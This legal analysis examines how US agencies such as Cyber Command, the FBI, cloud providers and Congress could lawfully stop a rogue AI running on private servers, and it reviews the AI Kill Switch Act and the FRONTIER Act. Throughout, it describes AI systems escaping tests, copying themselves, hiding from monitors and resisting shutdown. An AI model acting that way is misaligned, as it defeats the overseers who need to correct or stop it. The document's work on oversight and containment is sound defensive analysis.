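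Dreyer didn't claim that Logan had violated the Fourth Amendment, since anyone on the network could open Dreyer's shared folder. The rules on military involvement therefore barred a search that a private citizen with the same software could have carried out.

The court allowed the evidence because excluding evidence can set guilty people free, and courts do it only as a last resort. The majority blamed the violation on confusion inside the Navy rather than deliberate defiance. The government said the military was already changing its practices, and the department had issued its new regulations after Logan's search. The court gave the Navy a chance to correct itself but left open the possibility of excluding evidence if violations became widespread and repeated. Judge Marsha Berzon, who had written the 2014 opinion, warned that exclusion would be the right remedy if very similar violations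 happened again.

Three other judges would have ruled out exclusion unless Congress provided for it. Two of them saw no violation at all. They compared Logan to the Shore Patrol, sailors who look for misbehaving shipmates in a public bar and may call the local police if they see a civilian commit a crime. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the Shore Patrol doesn't search every bar in Washington, while Logan's query covered military and civilian computers throughout the state, as Ryan (2015) noted in *United States v. Dreyer*.

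A rogue AI's weights are also files with hash values. If Cyber Command knew those values, it could search servers across Virginia for matching copies and send the results to the FBI. That would closely resemble Logan's search but be more intrusive, because cloud customers don't usually open their storage to the public. Handing over the results wouldn't solve the problem, since Logan did that too.

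### Protecting the military's own networks

Logan's search would have been easier to defend legally if he had limited it to sailors. Under the military purpose doctrine, service members may take a direct part in an investigation or operation if its primary purpose is military, even if the police also benefit. The Ninth Circuit had earlier relied on this doctrine to uphold NCIS investigations into equipment stolen from a naval facility and into LSD on a military base. In Dreyer's case, it found no reasonable link between Logan's search and military bases, personnel or equipment.

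Defending Pentagon networks from the AI should qualify. If the AI was using the Denver company's server to corrupt missile warning data, Cyber Command would stop it to protect the data, and any benefit to the company or the police would be incidental. But a court would compare the stated purpose with what the team actually did. Logan offered a military reason in his subpoena request, but it didn't help him because nothing in his search reflected it. So Cyber Command could probably justify acting against the server used in the attack, but not hunting for every copy of the AI in Virginia because one copy once probed a Pentagon computer.

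In *Cyberspace and Posse Comitatus*, Hosler (2010), an Air Force major writing as a student, read the Act more strictly. He thought the military had to stop and hand the matter to a civilian agency once it traced an intrusion to a computer in the United States. He objected to this limit because attackers hide behind other people's machines, so the pursuit would end at a bystander's computer while the attack continued. He proposed letting the military keep tracking the attacker under a standing power modelled on the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops at home in certain emergencies.

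The military purpose cases suggest that Hosler overstated the restriction, though he may be right about how a cautious commander would behave. The military purpose doctrine removes only the objection under the Posse Comitatus Act and section 275, so the military would still need legal authority to enter the server.

### Troops in Los Angeles and Chicago

The Trump administration tried to extend the idea of protection much further in 2025. In June it sent about 4,000 National Guard members under federal control and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The troops' training slides listed twelve law enforcement functions that the Act forbade. Officials then told the troops that four of these, including crowd and traffic control, were lawful when done to protect federal property, personnel or functions.

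An Army representative also advised federal agencies by e-mail to replace "security" with "protection", and "surveillance" with "detect, monitor, and report", in their requests for troops. A lawyer could likewise be tempted to call an attack on the Denver company's server "network protection".

On September 2, 2025, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had willfully violated the Act. He found that troops had blocked traffic and set up perimeters for drug and immigration operations, and had sometimes outnumbered the federal agents they accompanied. He rejected the government's claim that the president has an inherent constitutional power to use troops for protection, because the Act allows only exceptions that the Constitution or Congress has "expressly" authorized. He accepted that soldiers can guard federal property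 without enforcing the law, but he did not accept that calling law enforcement "protection" makes it lawful.

Breyer's order applied only in California, and the appeals court put it on hold within days. Later rulings mostly concerned instead whether the president could take control of California's Guard in the first place. An appeals panel had sided with the president on that question in June and left the Posse Comitatus claims undecided, Courthouse News reported. Another panel returned the troops to Governor Gavin Newsom on December 31, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom's Control* (2025). By then the administration had withdrawn its request to keep control of them during its appeal, as shown by the order quoted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Tells Trump California National Guard Members Are No Longer His*. No higher court appears to have decided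 whether Breyer read the Act correctly, so a lawyer would have to check the status of the appeal from his order before relying on his opinion.

The administration backed down a week after losing in the Supreme Court. In *Trump v. Illinois*, decided on December 23, 2025, the Court refused for the time being to let the president deploy the Guard around Chicago. He had relied on a statute that lets him call up the Guard when he can't "execute the laws" with "the regular forces". The Court thought this statute probably applies only where the regular military could lawfully execute the laws, which is exceptional under the Posse Comitatus Act.

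The justices also noticed a tension in the government's case. The government relied on a statute about executing the laws, yet claimed that protecting federal agents and buildings does not count as executing them. The Court did not decide whether that claim was right.

### If there is no suspect

That unsettled claim matters for a rogue AI that nobody directs. A government lawyer could argue that stopping it executes no law, because the team would arrest nobody, gather no evidence and accuse nobody of a crime. Soldiers who clear fallen trees after a hurricane aren't enforcing the law, and the lawyer would say that removing a dangerous program is the same kind of work. William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department lawyer, took a related view in 1971, advising that troops who kept protesters from blocking federal employees' way to work would not be enforcing the law.

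The argument is strongest if the Denver company asks for help. The team would then be repairing a machine at its owner's request, and the company could tell the team to stop at any time. With no criminal investigation under way, it would be hard to identify any law the team was enforcing.

If the company refuses, the argument becomes much weaker. The Act does not mention suspects, and the Congressional Research Service reads the cases as applying it also to tasks the military performs solely for civilian government purposes. Protecting hospitals and banks from a runaway program would fit that description. Disabling the server against the company's wishes would also be an exercise of compulsory power over a company that has done nothing wrong.

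Section 275 also poses a problem because it covers a "seizure", and crashing the server would be one even if no one is a suspect. The government could reply that section 275 restricts only support for civilian law enforcement under the same chapter of Title 10. That argument has some force if the military acts alone to deal with a danger, but very little if the FBI has already opened a case, as it probably would have.

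The lawyer would also face a version of the problem in *Trump v. Illinois*. If the operation enforces no law, the government can't justify it by the hacking statute and must find authority elsewhere. Section 394 probably doesn't supply that authority, so Cyber Command would still lack permission to act even if the lawyer won the argument that the operation isn't law enforcement.

### The exceptions for weapons of mass destruction

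Congress has written exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act for other technical emergencies. Section 831 of Title 18, for example, makes it a crime to misuse nuclear material and lets the attorney general ask the secretary of defense for help enforcing that law. Both officials must agree that an emergency exists, meaning a serious threat to US interests that civilian police can't handle and that would seriously impair enforcement of the law without military help. The secretary must also find that helping won't harm military preparedness. The help can include arrests, searches and seizures, and the statute expressly overrides the Act.

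Section 282 of Title 10 covers biological and chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. It requires a request from the attorney general and a joint finding of an emergency. The military may help only if civilian experts aren't readily available and its special skills are "necessary and critical" to countering the weapon. Service members may then operate equipment to "monitor, contain, disable, or dispose of" the weapon or its parts. They generally may not make arrests or help search for evidence, unless someone's life is in immediate danger and the police can't act.

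Cyber Command would want the power to disable the AI, but section 282 only allows the military to "disable" a weapon. If an AI were running a laboratory that made nerve gas, the military could shut down the laboratory's equipment, and a lawyer could argue that the server controlling the equipment was part of the weapon. Section 282 would not cover an AI that cut off power to hospitals, however many people it endangered.

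No similar exception covers AI or cyber incidents. Nunn counted 26 statutes that expressly let the military execute the law in some situation, and none concerns computers. One allows the president to protect federal timber in Florida, and another protects owners' rights on islands where bird droppings were once collected for fertilizer. Others deal with intruders in national parks and with quarantines. Because Congress wrote exceptions for such small matters, a court would be unlikely to find an unwritten one for something as large as military action on private networks.

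An exception for AI would have to define the emergency by the danger itself, such as a threat to life or critical infrastructure from a system that its developer can't stop. Replacing "weapon" with "AI" in section 282 would not be enough, because that section supports the enforcement of particular crimes, and an AI that nobody directs may not involve one. The exception would also have to explicitly override both the Posse Comitatus Act and section 275.

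Congress would also need to rewrite the requirement that civilian experts be unavailable. Few civilians can safely dismantle a chemical weapon, but a cloud provider can usually switch off a server. Congress could require the attorney general to find that the provider, the developer and the FBI had all been unable to stop the AI in time. The law could then allow the military to isolate, pause or copy the machine, and to delete it only as a last resort, while leaving evidence collection to the FBI. It should also set a time limit and require notice to the owner.

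Nunn's report gives a reason for caution about adding to the list, since it argues that there are already too many exceptions.

### Who would enforce the Act

The Congressional Research Service knew of only "a handful" of prosecutions under the Act and concluded that compliance usually depends on the military's own restraint. Prosecutions are rare because the Justice Department would have to charge people for carrying out an operation that the president or the secretary of defense had probably ordered, and that its own lawyers might have approved.

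The Denver company couldn't sue for damages under the Act, which doesn't give private parties that right. It might have a Fourth Amendment claim instead. In a case arising from Wounded Knee, a federal appeals court allowed people to sue on the theory that an Army seizure that violated the Act was unreasonable. A state might also ask a court to stop a continuing operation, as California did, but an attack on a server could be over before anyone outside the government knew.

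Military lawyers and commanders would therefore be the main check. Their record in Los Angeles is mixed. At an Army briefing on June 7, 2025, everyone present agreed that federalized Guard troops could not enforce the law. The Defense Department's leadership then issued the instruction that allowed four of the forbidden functions, and the troops carried it out.

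## What the cloud provider, the FBI and civilian orders can do

The cloud provider could switch off the machine without involving the military. It needs no foreign nexus and no exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, because it controls the hardware and its contract lets it cut customers off. If the provider can't find the AI or won't act, the FBI can ask a judge for permission to access the machine. Federal officials have much less power to order a company to shut an AI down, though two bills in Congress would give them more.

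### Switching off the machine

Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets Amazon suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon or anyone else. An AI attacking hospitals from the Denver company's server would meet that condition, even though the Denver company has done nothing wrong. An AI that stays quiet and pays its bill is a harder case, but the provider could still act if someone had opened the account with a stolen credit card.

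The technicians should first cut the machine's network connection, so that the AI can't send commands or copy itself elsewhere. Next they should copy the disk and, if they can, the memory, which may hold the AI's latest instructions and the passwords it has stolen. They should stop the machine last, because turning off the power erases the memory. The provider also has to suspend the account. Many customers set their accounts to start a replacement whenever a machine fails, and an AI that controlled the account could use the same feature to restart itself.

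The developer can sometimes stop a rogue AI remotely. Many agents consist of a small program that sends requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The developer can stop such an agent by refusing its requests, wherever the program is running. This doesn't work if the AI has its own copy of the weights.

Cyber Command's offensive skills would add little here. Its teams train to break into computers whose owners won't cooperate, but the provider already controls the software that runs the customer's machine. The AI can't block a shutdown from inside that machine unless it has also taken over the provider's management systems. A military team breaking in from outside could alert the AI or damage evidence, and would probably be slower than the provider.

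The FBI can ask a provider to suspend an account, and the provider can agree for its own reasons. If officials threaten the provider, a court may treat the suspension as the government's act. A court may also treat a provider's search of a server as the government's act if an official requested it.

### Where offensive skill might still help

If the AI has taken over 300 customers' accounts, one of those accounts might run a hospital's patient records, and suspending it would cut off the records along with the AI. The provider would want someone to remove the AI and leave everything else running. Military teams and private incident response firms both have people who can do that, but the customer can hire a private firm without raising questions about using the armed forces.

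The case for outside help is stronger for machines that aren't in large data centers, such as old servers in office closets, home routers, and computers at small hosting firms with nobody on duty at night. A home router can't run a large model, which needs expensive specialized chips, but it can relay the AI's commands and hide where they come from. No single company can switch off thousands of routers, and most of their owners wouldn't know anything was wrong.

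A provider may also fail to find every copy of the AI. It could look for files with the same hash values as the AI's weights, but it would miss weights that were in encrypted storage or that the AI had altered. Billing records would narrow the search, since relatively few customers rent enough high-end chips to run a large model. The NSA might know from its work abroad which addresses the AI had contacted. That would help the provider find the AI, and the provider could then disable it without military help.

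Where no provider can act, someone has to enter a computer without the owner's permission. The FBI has an established way to do that.

### The remote-access warrant

A federal magistrate judge can ordinarily issue search warrants only for property in the judge's own district. If the FBI knows that the AI is in a particular Virginia data center, agents need only an ordinary warrant from a judge in that district, which they can serve on the provider.

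Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let a magistrate judge in a district connected to the crime approve remote searches of computers outside that district in two situations where an ordinary warrant would not work. The first is when technology conceals the computer's location, as when an intruder routes its traffic through an anonymity network. The second is an investigation of the hacking law's offense of damaging computers, in which the judge may approve a single warrant for the damaged computers if they are in five or more of the country's 94 federal judicial districts. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity or availability of data, so an AI that had altered files on each machine would probably have damaged it.

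The judge must still find probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime and that the computers hold evidence of it or property used to commit it. The warrant must specify what agents may search and take. Agents normally have at most 14 days to carry it out. They must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, though a court can let them delay the notice.

### Code the FBI has deleted from American computers

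In early 2021 hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange to break into thousands of e-mail servers and left behind web shells, small scripts that let them return and give the servers commands. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on March 2. Many owners removed the scripts themselves, but hundreds of American servers still had them in April. On April 9 a magistrate judge in Houston approved a warrant that let FBI agents delete them. The agents entered the passwords the hackers had set, copied each web shell as evidence and sent the server a command to delete it. The Justice Department announced the operation on April 13. The agents did not fix the flaws or look for other malicious software, so hackers could still have controlled a server afterward.

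A second operation targeted a botnet, or network of hijacked machines, that the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon used to hide its traffic while breaking into American critical infrastructure. The botnet consisted largely of outdated Cisco and Netgear routers in American homes and small offices. In December 2023 the FBI used court orders to delete the malicious software from hundreds of these routers and block their contact with the machines that controlled the botnet. Restarting a router removed the block and left the router open to infection again.

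The FBI later removed PlugX, another program used by Chinese state hackers, from about 4,258 American computers and networks. French police and a private security company had found a command that made the program delete itself. The FBI first tested the command to make sure it did no other damage. It obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on January 3, 2025, so the work took more than four months.

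The Justice Department's public accounts of these three operations describe the FBI and prosecutors as in charge and mention no role for the NSA or Cyber Command in deleting anything. In September 2024, the FBI disrupted a different Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices worldwide under a court's authority. The visible role of the NSA and Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force was to join the FBI in publishing an advisory on how that botnet worked.

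These cases show that the FBI can lawfully alter thousands of private computers without the military. They are weaker evidence of how well the FBI would do against a rogue AI. In two of them, agents used a channel the hackers had built into their own software, and in all three the code was small and stayed the same while the FBI studied it. An AI might have no command that makes it delete itself, and it might notice the first deletions and move to other machines. Four months would be far too slow, as would the five weeks between Microsoft's disclosure and the Houston warrant. A judge can approve a warrant by telephone within hours, so most of the delay would come from finding the machines and testing a method.

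### A warrant when there is no suspect

The FBI doesn't need to name a suspect to get a search warrant. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court held that police may search the property of someone they don't suspect if they have reason to believe that evidence of a crime is there. The FBI had a warrant to enter the Exchange servers even though their owners were victims.

A warrant requires probable cause of a crime, however. The offense of damaging computers requires that someone either knowingly sent harmful code and intended the damage, or intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. If nobody directs the AI, it's doubtful that anyone did either. This matters less at the start, when agents don't yet know whether a person is responsible. But as they find more evidence that nobody is in charge, their grounds for the next warrant weaken, even though the AI is just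 as dangerous. Agents must include that evidence in their application if it bears on probable cause, because a judge can later throw out a warrant they obtained by misleading the court.

A prosecutor could reply that the AI's developer might have ignored warnings or hidden evidence, which could itself be a crime, or that someone might have released the AI and concealed their role. A warrant to investigate either possibility would be proper if the agents had specific facts that pointed to a crime.

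Another difficulty is that Rule 41(b)(6) lets agents "seize or copy" information but doesn't mention deleting it. The Justice Department treats deletion as a way of seizing malicious code, and magistrate judges have accepted this, but usually after hearing only from the government. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the question. Deleting a hacker's web shell of a few lines is also easier to call a seizure than deleting an AI that has mixed its files with the owner's. The FBI, like a military team, would therefore be safer copying the machine and pausing it.

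### What the government can order now

A court can also order a company to help. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal judges issue orders that support their other lawful orders, including warrants. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI install a device that recorded the numbers a suspect dialed. The Court reasoned that the company was closely connected to the investigation and that helping would not burden it much. Both points would apply to a cloud provider whose server was attacking hospitals. But the order has to support a warrant or some other proceeding, so a judge can't use the Act on its own to shut down an AI.

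The Justice Department has also used civil lawsuits. In 2011 it sued 13 unnamed defendants in Connecticut over Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords from the computers it infected. The court let the government replace the servers that controlled Coreflood and send infected computers in the United States a command to stop running it. The government didn't have to identify the hackers to sue them as "John Does", but it still had to allege that somebody had committed fraud and illegal interception.

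CISA has no comparable power over private companies. Its emergency directives bind federal civilian agencies. It can subpoena an internet provider for the name of a customer whose critical infrastructure system has a security flaw, but then it can only warn the customer. President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI didn't create such a power, since it expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

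### The export directive of June 2026

Later that month, the government nevertheless got Anthropic to take two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. The Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling a particular company that it needs an export license for a particular product. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards.

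Mills calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights. The Biden administration had written a general rule on exporting weights in January 2025, but before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

The directive shows that officials can stop a commercial model without breaking into any computers, if its developer controls it and chooses to comply. Export law made this possible because it covers sending technology abroad and, in some cases, sharing it with foreigners in the United States. A company that can't tell which of its users are foreign may find it simplest to suspend a model for everyone.

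The episode doesn't show that export law could stop a rogue AI. Anthropic fully controlled both models, and the problem was what its customers might do with them. If an AI ran in Virginia against its developer's wishes, nobody would be exporting it. If it copied itself to Frankfurt, its weights would leave the country, but a license requirement wouldn't prevent the copying. Anthropic's suspension also doesn't show that a court would have upheld the letter. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thinks the episode shows a gap in the law. His office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" and that no law requires developers to keep a working means of intervening.

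### Two bills on shutdown orders

On July 23, 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the main power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director. The same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a broader bill on the oversight of advanced AI. Section 8 of that bill would give a similar power to the secretary of commerce.

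| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose computing for development would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Companies covered | Those that offer the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Any company that has trained such a model or begun to |
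| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Officials consulted | The commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Time limit on an order | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which the secretary can renew |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, plus up to 10 years in prison if willful |

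Neither bill gives the NSA or Cyber Command a role in these orders. The closest link is that Lieu's bill would require homeland security to consult the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA's intelligence work. It wouldn't require consulting the defense secretary.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Other violations of the act would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

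Four kinds of event count as covered incidents. The first is an AI sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, and the second is an AI hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The third is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission. Most of these require no harm, so officials could act before anyone was hurt.

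The secretary could then order any action proportionate to the incident, and the company would carry it out. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill would not give homeland security direct access to developers' servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

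The revenue test counts money earned from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, it would exclude a model released in March until at least the following January, however much the model earned in the meantime. The secretary could probably fix this gap, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and technology by rule, first within 90 days and then every year.

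The penalty might not deter the largest companies either. A company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so paying a penalty of $20 million a day could cost less than obeying the order. The government could also ask a court for an order, and ignoring a judge would be much riskier.

A more serious limit is that the order goes to the company that operates the model. It would work well on an AI in the developer's own data center but would do little about a copy on the Denver company's server if the developer had no access there. The Denver company wouldn't be covered unless it offered the model to others and met the revenue test, and a cloud provider that only rented out the machine might not be "operating" the AI. Officials would still need the provider's cooperation or the FBI's warrant to deal with the copy on the Denver company's server.

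### Incidents that begin in a test

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill may not cover that attack. A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

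Homeland Security could answer the first point by noting that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left once they were inside another company's computers. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and that its test was still running when the agents attacked. The department's argument seems closer to the bill's purpose, but an ongoing attack would be a bad time to argue over it.

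The exclusion is reasonable because testers deliberately try to provoke the listed behavior, such as hiding from monitors or resisting shutdown. If every successful test triggered a report and a possible shutdown order, companies would have an incentive to test less. Congress could keep the exclusion but limit it to tests whose effects stay inside the developer's own systems. Homeland Security couldn't make that change itself, because its power to update definitions by rule doesn't extend to "covered incident".

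The second point is harder to rebut. OpenAI earned nothing from a research model it never sold, so that model would fail both the revenue test and the requirement that a company offer it to others. The department might rewrite those definitions, but until then, the most advanced models would be outside the law while developers were still testing them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add and rule out

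Obernolte's bill would reach those models, because its orders could stop "development, deployment, or internal use" and it has no exclusion for testing. But its trigger is much harder to meet. It requires a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out an attack or other crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The theft of passwords at Hugging Face probably wouldn't have met that standard unless officials had evidence that the agents were about to do something much worse. Both bills could therefore fail to cover the July attack, Lieu's because of where the attack started and Obernolte's because it did too little damage.

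In an emergency, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order without warning the developer. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order with evidence. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could block the provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. It might also bind a cloud provider that kept running the model for the developer after learning of the order. The order wouldn't clearly bind a provider whose customer had a stolen copy, because the power covers only what the developer itself does with the model.

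Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could limit a developer's work with a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, confirms that reading. Another export letter like the one to Anthropic, or an order to Cyber Command to disable a model on its developer's own servers, would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on that ground. A president might argue that Congress can't limit the commander in chief in this way.

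The restriction has gaps. Officials could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, and a developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their actual reason. The restriction probably wouldn't block an FBI warrant, because a warrant is based on a crime. It also may not cover an AI that has left its developer's systems, because stopping that AI doesn't limit the developer's own use of the model. Cyber Command's position would then be the same as it is today.

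### Objections to a shutdown power

Shutting down a widely used model could harm people who depend on it, such as patients at hospitals that use it to schedule surgery. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by requiring the department, when it writes its rules, to consider slower steps, such as limiting the model's computing power or moving customers to an earlier version. The department must also consider the danger to critical infrastructure. But the emergency section requires only that an order be proportionate, and an official acting in an emergency may not know which hospitals use the model, so companies would need to know that in advance.

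A government could also misuse the power against a company it disliked. Lieu's bill makes this easier than Obernolte's does. It requires consultation with two other officials but not their agreement, it sets no end date for the order, and its trigger of "concealment" of an "intention" is vague when applied to software. The bill provides for review by an appeals court and requires a report to Congress, but a company could lose most of its customers before the court ruled. Adding the time limits and written findings from Obernolte's bill would reduce the risk without slowing the first order much.

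One practical objection to Lieu's bill is that CISA's staff has shrunk. The agency would have to judge whether an AI was hiding something from its monitors, then inspect the company to check that it had complied. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said on November 17 that Congress should make sure CISA has enough staff, technology and money, MeriTalk reports. Under his own bill, developers would instead have to give the NSA access to their models for a review of up to 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and generally follow its recommendations before deployment. The review would help officials learn what a model could do, but the bill wouldn't let the NSA stop one already running.

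The loudest dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about a provision that would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as incident reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the bill for displacing state laws when its own version might not survive review, and for dropping protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection bears directly on emergency orders. In July, an employee might have been the first person able to tell the government that an unreleased model had escaped. The bill would let members of the public report incidents but would not protect that employee's job.

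### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is law. On November 26 Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and he wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on January 3. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed six sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, three from each party. In September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but by late November the bill was still changing.

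One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had asked for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). On November 19 Trahan outlined a version that would preserve stronger state laws and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reported six days later that she had not released the full text. It also described Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal to require federal charters for AI companies and let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns.

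Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest from both parties in several areas of AI law but considers the timing uncertain, since President Trump can veto what the new majority passes (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Until one of these bills or a similar one becomes law, homeland security can ask a developer to shut down an AI but can't force the developer to do it.

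## How a civilian agency requests military or NSA help

The FBI and CISA can investigate a rogue AI and help its victims, but either agency might not have enough people who can remove an intruder from hundreds of machines without breaking them. Cyber Command and the NSA have such people, and a civilian agency can borrow them by asking the Defense Department, much as a state can get soldiers to fill sandbags during a flood. The military calls this defense support of civil authorities, and the civilian agency stays in the lead.

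### Which agency leads

Presidential Policy Directive 41 assigns a lead civilian agency to each part of the work. President Obama signed it in July 2016, after hackers broke into the government's personnel office and the Democratic National Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 41*.

The White House directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) gives the FBI the lead on "threat response", which means investigating the attack, collecting evidence, working out who is responsible and looking for ways to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security, through a center that is now part of CISA, leads "asset response", helping victims protect their systems, fix weaknesses and limit the damage. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. A private victim such as the Denver company remains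 responsible for its own operations and customers.

These leads apply to a "significant cyber incident", meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, or the public's confidence, liberties, health or safety. The agencies can then form a joint group to coordinate their work. After Russian hackers compromised software made by SolarWinds in 2020, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office formed one with support from the NSA. Agencies in such a group can't use each other's legal powers, because the directive leaves each agency's authority unchanged.

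The military does not lead any of these lines of effort. The Atlantic Council's *Cyber and Deterrence* (2017) noted that the draft National Cyber Incident Response Plan, written to implement the directive, mentioned defense activities but left the lead to Homeland Security and other agencies.

Some rogue AI incidents may not count as cyber incidents, because the directive's definition requires a danger to computers, the information on them or infrastructure they control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October guidance for companies that test AI agents, uses a different term, "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI). An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and compromises its operator's controls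 in doing so.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) distinguishes ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI is the source. The two often overlap, as they did at Hugging Face. But if an AI spent its owner's money through an account it had permission to use, that might be only a control incident, and Directive 41 wouldn't clearly put anyone in charge of the response.

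### Whether the directive and the plan still stand

Public sources don't fully settle whether these arrangements are still in force. CISA was relying on Directive 41 in December 2024, when it published a draft update of the 2016 response plan. A lawyer would need to find out whether CISA finalized that update. The lawyer would also need to ask the White House whether the directive is still in force, since a president can replace one without publishing the replacement, as President Trump did with President Obama's directive on cyber operations.

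Some of the offices named in the directive have changed. The White House cybersecurity coordinator was supposed to chair the directive's policy group. The White House abolished that post in 2018, although the directive allows for a successor. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced plans to fold the center responsible for intelligence support into other parts of her office.

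The agencies would probably divide the work in much the same way without the directive, because statutes give the FBI its power to investigate federal crimes and CISA its power to help victims who ask for it. They might disagree about who should chair meetings.

### Borrowed authority

When Cyber Command supports a civilian agency, it acts under that agency's authority and may do only what the agency itself could lawfully do on the server. CISA may work on the Denver company's server only with the company's permission, so a military team supporting CISA needs the same permission and has to stop if the company withdraws it. A team supporting the FBI could do more, because a warrant lets the FBI enter machines without the owner's consent, but only the machines and purposes that the warrant covers.

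The FBI can get expert help from the military for an operation that is already lawful, but its request doesn't give a Cyber Command team the same powers as FBI agents. Service members generally may not take a direct part in a search or seizure, even when a judge has approved it.

### How a request works

The general rules are in the Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010), also known as Directive 3025.18, which the department last amended in 2018. It still appeared in August 2026 on the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

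The status of the rules written specifically for cyber incidents is less certain. In April 2016 GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that the Pentagon's guidance did not clearly define who in the department would do what in a domestic cyber incident. The next year the department issued Directive-type Memorandum 17-007, an interim policy on defense support to cyber incident response.

*Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022) reports that the memorandum was due to expire in June 2021, while the department was turning it into a permanent rule. By May 2026 it was no longer on the Department of War list of current memorandums. An October 2025 Department of Defense list of instructions covers support for police and use of the National Guard, but not cyber incidents. The department may have moved the policy somewhere less visible or let it lapse. An agency would still be wise to follow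 the old conditions, because they mostly concern consent, which it needs anyway unless it has a warrant.

The lead agency normally makes the request, and in some cases a military liaison called a defense coordinating officer checks it first, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Denver company can't make the request on its own. The president or the secretary of defense can also authorize support without a request.

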